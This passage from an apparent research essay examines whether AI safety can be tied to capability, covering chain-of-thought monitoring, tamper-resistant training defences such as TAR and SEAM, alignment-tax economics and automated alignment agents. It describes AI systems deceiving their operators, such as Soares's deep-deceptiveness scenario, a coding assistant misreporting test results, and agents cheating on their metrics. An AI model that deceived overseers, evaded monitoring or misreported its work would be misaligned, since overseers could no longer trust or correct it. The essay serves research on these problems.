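But the architecture only requires the model to write something, which need not be ordinary English or an honest account of what it is doing. Reasoning is readable mainly because models learned to write from human text, and later training can change that. Korbak and his co-authors warn that rewarding only final answers could let the writing drift from normal language, and that penalising suspicious thoughts could teach a model to leave them out. An architecture that kept its working memory in internal numbers would remove the need for text. Greater depth also weakens the requirement, since a model with 120 layers could do the same 600 steps with four intermediate tokens.

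Siddiqui and colleagues also call this kind of monitoring fragile. But they cite work arguing that written reasoning reflects a model's actual reasoning much better when the model needs it to solve a complex problem than when it is justifying an answer after the fact. This fits the idea that the text is informative because the model needs it.

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though it still reasons in text, so the safety byproduct weakened as capability rose, without a switch to a new architecture. Hard problems may still require written working, but a model that needs the text may have considerable freedom over what to put in it. In general, if a tie exists because hard tasks need a safety property, it lasts only as long as the easiest way of doing those tasks needs that property.

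### When the model finds its own way around

In his essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares describes a bypass that involves no outside attacker. He imagines an AI working on a hard scientific problem. Its developers have trained it to abandon any line of thought that leads towards deceiving them, but the training hasn't changed the fact that deceiving them would help it finish the work.

The AI also has general problem-solving skills. It notices when it is stuck, restates the problem in more abstract terms, solves the abstract version and translates the answer back. None of these skills is deceptive, and the developers want all of them. But the AI also uses them when its training against deception keeps interrupting its thoughts. The abstract problem doesn't look like deception, so the training doesn't stop the AI from solving it. When the AI carries out the solution, it deceives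 the operators.

The coding assistant could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose its developers have trained it never to write that a failed test passed. It has also learned to save time by running only the relevant tests, and to keep its summaries short. It could decide that the three failing tests aren't relevant, skip them, and report truthfully that every test it ran had passed. The developers can't remove its ability to choose tests and summarise results, because both are part of the capability they want.

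Siddiqui and colleagues describe a parallel problem with knowledge. Even if developers remove a dangerous fact from a model, the model might work it out from harmless facts and general reasoning. This is less worrying than Soares's scenario in one respect, because it can happen when a user asks, without the model having any aim of its own.

The best reply to Soares is that his story wrongly treats the aversion to deception as a filter on individual thoughts, separate from the AI's real aim. An AI that cared whether people ended up with false beliefs would judge the finished plan by that standard, however it had arrived at the plan. Similarly, an honest accountant who realises that a series of innocent-looking transactions would mislead investors doesn't go ahead with them. A more capable AI would also be better at recognising that a roundabout plan is deceptive, so on this view, capability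 could make the aversion more reliable.

The reply holds only if training has produced an aversion to the outcome, and the evidence on that is mixed. Good conduct spread in the OpenAI experiment, which suggests something broader than a filter. But the other model quoted its trading charter and then broke it, so recognising a violation doesn't always prevent one. Both models were far less capable than the AI in the essay.

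### Training a model to resist retraining

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences against harmful retraining into two strategies. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but tries to make its general ability collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

The idea of a self-destructing model comes from Henderson and colleagues. They wanted a released model to be no better a starting point for a harmful task than a model with random parameters. If $\theta$ stands for the released parameters, $\theta_r$ for random ones, $f$ for a way of adapting a model and $M$ for its performance on the harmful task, the attacker's advantage is

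$$E = \max_f M(f(\theta)) - \max_f M(f(\theta_r)),$$

and the aim is to bring $E$ down to zero or below.

Their experiment used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to identify each person's profession but not their gender. Identifying gender stood in for a government's attempt to pick out members of a persecuted group. The researchers replaced every pronoun with "they", because otherwise even a random model learned to identify gender from ten examples. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who taught the model to identify gender, then adjusted the starting parameters to make that attacker do worse. Simulated attacks of 16 steps kept real attackers close to the performance of a random model, even when they trained for up to 1,000 steps, and the model could still identify professions.

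This model is only a poor starting point for one task and doesn't destroy itself, despite the name, so Zloczower and colleagues class the method as anchoring. Developers also have to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the same approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TAR, minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

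where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack. The first term is small when the safeguard survives the attack. The second is small when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text hasn't moved far. The two values of $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

In one test, the safeguard was meant to keep the model from answering questions related to biological weapons. After a range of attacks, an undefended model answered 70.5% of them correctly and the TAR model 35.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. But TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three subject areas.

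Hossain and colleagues later tested a published TAR model and found a larger loss of capability. Before any tampering, it scored about 18% on their general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Around 8 points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The defence lowered the worst harmfulness they could produce by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A safeguard that lowers performance this much brings back the alignment tax that tying safety to capability was supposed to remove.

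### A trap built from gradients

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) directly tie a model's ordinary abilities to its safeguards. Their method, SEAM, uses harmful requests with harmful answers, the same requests with refusals, and ordinary instructions with good answers.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the model's loss on the harmful answers, and $g_b$ the gradient of its loss on the ordinary ones. Loss measures error, so retraining moves the parameters against the gradient. After a small harmful retraining step of size $\eta$, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by roughly

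$$-\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a, g_b).$$

If both gradients have length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.01, a cosine of 0.5 means that the step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.005, so harmful retraining slightly improves the model. With a cosine of −0.5, the same step raises the ordinary loss by 0.005. SEAM therefore includes the cosine itself as a term to minimise:

$$L_{\text{sd}} = \cos(g_a, g_b).$$

One step does little damage, and an attacker might need only a few. So a second term, $L_{\text{ul}}$, rewards the model for having a high loss on harmful answers. This puts the released model further from what the attacker wants, and the attacker has to take more damaging steps to get there. Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to this term, because otherwise it could wreck the model before release. A third term, $L_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to refuse the harmful requests, which also helps to keep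 it stable. The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

Minimising the cosine requires knowing how the gradients change as the parameters move, and calculating this exactly takes too much computation for a large model. SEAM estimates the change by shifting the parameters very slightly and computing the gradients again. When the shift was much too small or too large, the model lost either ordinary ability or much of the self-destructive effect.

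Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, with Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests going from 51.6% to 50.8%. People could still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. After such fine-tuning, its accuracy on school mathematics was slightly lower (17.3% against 18.8%), but its score for following instructions was higher (43.7% against 40.4%). It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original, 16% against 24%.

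The researchers built the trap with seven categories of harmful request, then retrained the model on seven others to test whether the trap would cover unfamiliar kinds of harm.

| | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest retraining | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
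| Strongest retraining | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Under the strongest retraining, the SEAM model lost 24.3 points of general ability and the undefended model lost 2.7. That 21.6-point difference is the kind of result the removal test is meant to detect. The undefended model is a slightly imperfect control because it had also learned to refuse. But when the researchers left out the cosine term, retraining barely affected general ability, so the trap caused the collapse, not the harmful data itself. Developers can evidently make capability depend on a safeguard deliberately.

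The result for the weakest retraining is less reassuring. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its general score exceeds 30%. The SEAM model narrowly meets that definition, with scores of 11.7% and 49.7%, although it was still less than half as harmful as the undefended model.

SEAM needs a set of ordinary examples, and the researchers don't know which set would make the trap strongest. They tested some attacks adapted to the defence, but leave open how well SEAM would resist retraining designed to preserve the model's capabilities. They also lacked the resources to test very large models.

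### Whether the trap lasts

A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing a model, and an attacker can then decide how long to retrain it. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models, with three retraining settings for each combination. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after retraining than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B in the strongest retraining setting, the defended models' final scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

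One of the six defences still kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as capability fell, which is how a self-destructing model is supposed to work. SEAM wasn't among the six, so its durability under this test is unknown.

*SDD* (2025), a related defence, relies entirely on training data, which makes it the closest of these methods to the original proposal. It teaches the model to respond to harmful requests with high-quality but unrelated answers. Retraining the model towards harmful answers then has to make those good answers less likely, which is intended to make the model worse at answering anything. However, the defence seems to have achieved very little in Hossain and colleagues' tests, where average harmfulness after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended level for both chat models.

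Zloczower and colleagues point out the general weakness, which is that nothing enforces the protection after release. SEAM makes two gradients oppose each other at the released parameters, but gradients change as the parameters move. The OGPSA experiments had the same problem when protected directions went out of date during training. A developer can recalculate them, but an attacker has no reason to. In the geometric model, this corresponds to an attacker choosing a larger limit $B$ than the developer planned for.

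### What these designs protect

Even a permanent trap would tie capability to the absence of harmful retraining, not to good values. SEAM's objective doesn't cover honesty towards users, so a coding assistant that tells them all 40 tests passed when three failed could go through SEAM training and keep both its programming ability and its habit of lying.

The objective also works with whatever data the developer supplies, so someone could use it to protect flattery or political bias by treating examples of candour as the harmful set. Even a well-meaning developer who later found a mistake in the protected behaviour might have trouble correcting it without damaging the model.

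A proposal called structural value alignment would repeatedly train a model on the values themselves as it gained new abilities, until the model could no longer perform well without them. So far, this dependence is an untested prediction.

### Separating capability control from alignment

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of tying safety to capability. They argue that developers should treat capability control, meaning hard limits on what a system may do, as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment depends on context, since an answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. For a few capabilities, such as giving detailed help with making a pathogen more lethal, they want a limit that applies in every context.

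They would enforce such limits at several levels: in the training data, in the model's parameters, and in the surrounding system, which can filter requests and answers or restrict access to tools. One objection is that a perfectly aligned model wouldn't need any of this. They reply that hard limits are a backstop for when alignment fails. Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove the dangerous parts cleanly. Virology, for example, is useful for making both vaccines and pathogens. They accept the difficulty but think making misuse harder is worthwhile, because most attackers have limited resources.

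They also conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment, causes most of the alignment tax, especially the loss of performance. If so, tying alignment to capability would leave most of that loss in place, because the hard limits would remain. Their main evidence is that safety-trained models refuse harmless requests, which makes the models less useful but doesn't show that they reason less well. TAR's 10.6-point loss fits the conjecture better. But Niu and colleagues made two models refuse far more harmful requests with little loss on most tests, so the size of the tax seems to depend heavily on the method.

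The two approaches can work together. A tie is meant to make bypassing harder, while removing dangerous knowledge makes it less rewarding, since someone who strips the refusals from a model that never learned the material gains much less. For open-weight models, Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence, because anyone who runs such a model can switch off the filters around it and retrain it.

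## What coupling would do to the alignment tax and to competition between developers

Even if someone finds a way to tie safety to capability, developers will compare it with other uses of the same money before adopting it. Suppose a coupled training recipe, whose data both raise ability and teach honest reporting, would raise a company's model from 70 to 74 on a set of general tests and cost $3 million. An uncoupled recipe would produce the same gain for $2 million but teach nothing about honesty.

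The coupled recipe makes the model 4 points better than leaving it alone, so anyone selling it could truthfully say that its performance tax is negative. But it costs $1 million more than the uncoupled recipe, which produces the same ability, so a company that cares only about ability and money will avoid it.

### Which alternative counts

The LessWrong entry *Alignment tax* compares an aligned system with "an unaligned alternative" and leaves open which one. When developers compete, the cheapest one matters most. Let $K_{\text{safe}}(c)$ be the lowest cost of building a safe model with ability $c$, and $K_{\text{any}}(c)$ the lowest cost of building any model with that ability, safe or unsafe. The tax is then

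$$T(c) = K_{\text{safe}}(c) - K_{\text{any}}(c),$$

which is $1 million in the example. A safe model is also one of the models that $K_{\text{any}}$ covers, so $K_{\text{any}}$ can't be higher than $K_{\text{safe}}$, and the tax can't fall below zero. A negative tax therefore always comes from a comparison with something other than the best available option.

If ability required safety, nobody could build an unsafe model with ability $c$, and the tax would be zero. Ability could still be expensive. If the uncoupled recipe stopped working, every company would have to pay $3 million for the 4 points, but none could get ahead by leaving safety out. The tax is also zero if the cheapest recipe merely happens to be safe, but only until somebody finds a cheaper unsafe one.

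The choice of baseline greatly affects how much capability safety data appears to add. Zhao and colleagues' mid-training kept nearly all of its capability gain when they left out the harmful requests, so a competitor deciding whether to include that safety data would gain almost no capability from it.

A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* similarly argued that if a company knows a more cost-effective way to raise capability, spending the money on alignment instead is a positive tax. The authors replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That may be true, but showing it would require comparing those techniques with the best capability research.

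Another comment on the post separates three quantities that people might call the alignment tax:

- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world drastically) than the nearest dangerous one;
- how much harder we should expect transformative AI to be to build if it has to be safe, given the ways it is likely to be developed;
- how much alignment work takes away from capability on average.

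Even if alignment work improves capability on average, safe AI can remain harder to build than dangerous AI. Suppose the nearest dangerous system is ten years away and the nearest safe one is twelve. If alignment research that also improves capability brought both a year closer, the dangerous system would still arrive two years earlier. The authors accepted this and said they wanted techniques that would make the safe route the best choice for anyone trying to build the most capable AI. That is a much stronger condition than improving capability.

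### How much a small tax matters

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) disputes the idea that even a small tax is fatal. It argues that competition would punish every small extra cost only in an efficient market, and that the market for AGI will probably be extremely inefficient in the near term. A company with a long lead over its rivals could pay an extra $1 million and hardly notice.

The essay also points out that some dangerous abilities have no customers. In a well-known scenario, an AI kills everyone to fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. Nobody today would pay for an AI that plans that far ahead, so preventing such planning costs almost nothing. This is a good argument about very long-term planning, but it doesn't extend to dangerous abilities that sell well, such as finding security flaws.

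*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a formal model of competing developers. Each divides its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. Coupling would weaken this trade-off, because some of the money spent on performance would also buy safety.

Developers could instead concentrate the tax on a few dangerous actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, carefully vetted AI agents only for tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If these agents cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones and handle 0.1% of actions, total cost relative to ordinary agents is

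$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.099,$$

or about 10% more. The saving depends on picking out the right actions. A company that had to send 1% of actions to the expensive agents, because it couldn't tell precisely which were dangerous, would nearly double its costs. Concentrating the tax therefore suits a task like changing an AI company's own training code, which people can recognise as critical in advance. It does less about a coding assistant's false reports, which could turn up in any job, and coupling would have an advantage there.

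### Costs outside the model

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that any plan for AGI will include what he calls safety-capabilities dials, settings that developers can turn towards more safety or more capability. None of his four examples depends on what the model has learned.

Testing before release helps capability up to a point, because developers learn what their system does, but beyond that it takes time, staff and computing power away from building the next system. Human oversight slows an AI down, because the AI has to wait for people to understand and approve its plans. An AI with unrestricted internet access, money and extra computers can do more, but it can also do more damage if its alignment fails. And an AI that follows laws and social norms will pass up some very effective actions.

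Four examples don't prove that every possible design has such a dial. Even with a perfectly coupled model, developers would need a great deal of testing to become certain it was safe, though testing beyond that point would add no safety. Coupling could lower the performance tax but leave Jan Leike's other two kinds of alignment tax, development and delay, almost as high as before.

Byrnes would reject a plan that lets developers trade safety for capability only if an unsafe AI could do things that a safe one couldn't do even with more time and money, and the safe AI would also be too weak to help with research on making superhuman AI safe. Otherwise, he thinks the lower the alignment tax, the better.

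Koen Holtman objected to that last claim in the comments. He thinks people who work on governance need dials they can force every selfish developer to use, through law or an agreement between governments. In his view, the size of the tax then matters less than whether outsiders can detect a violation. Byrnes agreed that dials should be easy to audit and added this to his post, but he maintained that the size of the tax matters too. He argued that more people comply with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% one, and that no enforcement is complete when someone could do AGI research in a hidden basement or on a barge at sea.

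A selfish company will skip the alignment tax $T$ if it exceeds the expected penalty, $pF$, where $p$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is the fine. With a tax of $1 million, a 10% chance of detection and a fine of $5 million, the expected penalty is only $0.5 million, so the company saves money by not complying. Compliance would become cheaper if the chance of detection rose to 25% or the tax fell to $0.4 million.

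Coupling would lower the alignment tax, but inspectors might find it hard to tell whether a company had used it. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a company ran a required test. But a model that behaves well during an inspection could have been trained with or without coupling, so the inspector would need access to the training data and proof that the company had trained the model on it.

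### When developers trade usefulness for safety

All this assumes that developers weigh usefulness against safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* sets out when they do. In its model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness, called its safety budget, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People concerned about safety can try to enlarge the budget or invent measures that reduce risk more for the same loss of usefulness.

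The model fits what Redwood Research calls a rushed reasonable developer, which shares Redwood's concerns but has a competitor close behind. It can also fit a developer that doesn't share those concerns but will make concessions up to some limit, for example because valuable employees threaten to quit. The employees can then choose the concessions that reduce risk the most.

In these cases, coupling that causes little slowdown would be valuable even if it didn't make the model fully safe. Suppose a developer will accept a 5% slowdown for the sake of safety, and training the model to report honestly currently accounts for 3 of those 5 points. If coupling eliminated the slowdown from that training, the developer could use all 5 points for testing and monitoring. Redwood Research adds that a more capable developer can accept a larger slowdown for safety if each further gain in capability is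 worth less to it than the last. It expects this effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals.

The model works badly when pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is safe, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, so how easy a measure is to explain and verify may matter more than how much it reduces risk. A change to the mixture of training data is hard to explain and harder to verify, so a developer might skip it in favour of something more visible, even if the change cost very little.

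A legal limit on risk would restore the efficient trade-off, because developers would look for the cheapest way to meet it. Redwood Research considers a meaningful limit implausible. It expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks governments that believed this would take far more drastic action.

### A tax that changes with capability

A tie can work for one generation of models and fail for the next, so a single figure for the tax may soon be out of date. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax as a function of capability. Let $C$ be the total investment in capability so far, and $S(C)$ the total investment in safety needed to avert the danger at that level. The required tax is

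$$\tau(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}.$$

He distinguishes problems that people can solve once from problems that keep returning. Fire safety is an example of the first kind, because fire-resistant materials still work in much taller buildings. Computer security is an example of the second, because every change in computer systems gives attackers new openings. If a permanent solution requires 10 units of investment, the tax is 10% when capability investment is 100 and only 1% when it is 1,000. If safety always needs a tenth as much investment as capability, the tax stays at 10%. Most real problems combine the two, requiring a large investment at first and a smaller, continuing one afterward.

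Cotton-Barratt guesses that how high the tax peaks matters most for coordination. A peak of 0.1% would be easy to pay, while a peak of 1,000 times the spending on capability would require extraordinary cooperation. He then considers how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts, and the level at which the tax finally settles.

If safety stayed tied to capability at every level, the required alignment tax would stay low, because investment in capability would produce much of the necessary safety. But developers who relied on the tie would have done little other safety work, so it could be dangerous if the tie broke at some level. If a larger model found an easier cue that did the same job as the safety feature, the required tax would jump, and developers would have seen no sign of this in earlier models.

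In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Earlier systems would struggle to take power, and researchers will probably understand alignment far better by the time much stronger ones exist. In between, AI may automate research on capability faster than research on safety, partly because progress in capability is easier to measure. He isn't very confident, but if he is right, results from today's models are weak evidence of whether coupling will keep the tax low when it matters most.

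### The objection that coupling speeds up capability

A method that makes AI safer and more capable could still raise the total risk, because some alignment work may advance capability more than it advances protection against the resulting dangers. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the relative progress problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*.

Expected harm is the likelihood of a disaster multiplied by its size. If a coupled method doubles the potential harm by making models more capable and cuts the likelihood by 30%, expected harm becomes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times what it was. In general, if capability multiplies potential harm by $k$ and safety cuts the likelihood by a fraction $r$, the method lowers expected harm only when

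$$r > 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

A doubling of potential harm requires a cut of more than half, and a tripling requires one of more than two thirds.

Guest and colleagues describe several ways alignment work can speed up capability gains. It can make AI systems more useful, so they earn more money for the next round of training and help more with AI research. Insights from alignment can also carry over to capability work. For example, one team said it could not have increased how much text its models process without inspiration from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers may also relabel capability projects as safety work to get funding. However, so many people already work on capability that accidental insights from alignment may add little.

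The usual reply appeals to differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce risk. If companies will pursue more powerful AI anyway, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* assumes, coupling should be compared with a future where they pursue it without the added safety. In the example, potential harm doubles either way, and the coupled method lowers expected harm from 2 to 1.4.

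Whether a coupled method reduces total harm depends on how soon the extra capability would have arrived without it. In a hypothetical ten-year period, expected harm is 1 unit per year at today's capability. At the higher capability, it is 1.4 units per year with the coupled method and 2 with uncoupled methods. If everyone adopts the coupled method now, the total is 14. If nobody does and uncoupled methods reach the same capability in two years, the total is 2 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 18, so the coupled method reduces harm. If uncoupled methods take eight years, the total is 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 12, so the coupled method increases harm. The totals with and without the coupled method are equal if uncoupled methods take six years. The case for coupling is therefore weakest for methods that bring a large capability gain nobody else was about to find, which are also the methods companies would most want to adopt.

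The calculation also assumes that making models safer reduces the relevant harm. In a talk on existential risk from superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) says that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies. For instance, coupling honesty to programming ability would do little to stop someone from using an honest model to develop a weapon.

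### When developers respond to safety by taking more risk

Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose a release would be worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society, while a disaster would mean a loss of 50 for the developer and 200 for society. The developer will release the system if the probability of disaster is below 20%, but society benefits only if it is below 10%. Alignment work that lowers the probability from 30% to 15% leads the developer to release the system, which leaves society worse off than if the developer had withheld it.

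*Notes on risk compensation* analyses how a developer might use up a gain in safety by pushing capability further. The name comes from research on driving, where the economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that people largely offset safer cars by driving more dangerously. In the essay's main example, the probability of survival can be written as $e^{-C/S}$, where $C$ is capability and $S$ is safety work. A lab chooses $C$ to maximise

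$$e^{-C/S}(C + k),$$

where $k$ is the value it places on life without advanced AI, if extinction counts as zero. The best choice is $C = S - k$, or no advanced AI at all if $S$ is below $k$.

With $k = 1$ and $S = 2$, the lab chooses a capability of 1 and the probability of survival is 61%. If safety work doubles to $S = 4$, the lab chooses a capability of 3 and the probability falls to 47%. If the lab considers life without AI as bad as extinction ($k = 0$), the probability of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does.

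These results assume that the value of capability to the lab keeps growing without limit. Where benefits level off, more safety eventually reduces risk. Early safety improvements in aircraft led to more crashes because they made planes safe enough for people to use, but later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. The essay leaves open how large the effect is for AI.

If coupling makes safety rise in proportion to capability, so that $S = sC$, the probability of survival is $e^{-1/s}$ at every level of capability. It is 61% if $s$ is 2 and 90% if $s$ is 10. More capability no longer makes a disaster more likely, as the proposal promises, but the lab also loses its reason to stop. Survival then depends entirely on the ratio $s$, and a developer who overestimated it would find out only after building very capable systems.

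The possibility of acceleration also affects who should pay for coupled methods. Companies already have good reasons to fund work that makes their products more useful, so Guest and colleagues want governments and charities to favour the work that most reduces large risks relative to the usefulness it adds. A coupled recipe that was already the cheapest way to gain ability would need no public money. The recipe that costs $3 million when its rival costs $2 million is a better candidate for a subsidy, because slightly over $1 million would make it the cheaper choice.

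### Cheaper alignment without coupling

Automation may lower the tax in a different way, by having AI systems do the alignment work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with very little human help. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten alignment failures in small open models. These failures included deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

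Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the results. For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these shares $g_1, \dots, g_n$ with a geometric mean,

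$$(g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n)^{1/n},$$

so that a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and made no progress on a third would score zero. They rejected methods that caused a clear loss in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A monitor also blocked agents from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

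The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with 20% for the human ideas, but the 20% is an average, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

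An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 doesn't include GPUs or the work of building benchmarks.

In an early test on a frontier model, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the scores. Anthropic's full training also has to address many other failures.

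These methods reduce the development tax and keep the measured performance tax low, but they don't make capability depend on safety. The researchers selected them for improving safety while leaving capability roughly unchanged, which makes safety and capability closer to independent. A company could still skip the safety training and keep the capability, though it would have less to gain from doing so.

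Automation could also make coupling cheaper. If the coupled recipe's extra $1 million went mainly to writing and checking data, and agents could do that work for a tenth of the price, the cost difference between the two recipes would shrink toward $100,000.

The savings are real only if the work is sound. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact and is less reassuring. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and the metrics often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve.

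Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about errors that nobody notices. Much alignment research requires judgements that are hard to check, so agents could make a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures with existing benchmarks, but they didn't test whether the gains would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

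They also warn that automation may speed up alignment less than capability. Some failures may appear only when an AI works independently for days, so each experiment on them would take much longer than 30 minutes. Suppose a generation of models needs $100 million of capability research and $10 million of safety research, a tax of 10%. If automation cut the cost of capability research to a tenth but the cost of safety research only to a fifth, they would cost $10 million and $2 million. Safety research would cost $8 million less, but the tax would double to 20%.
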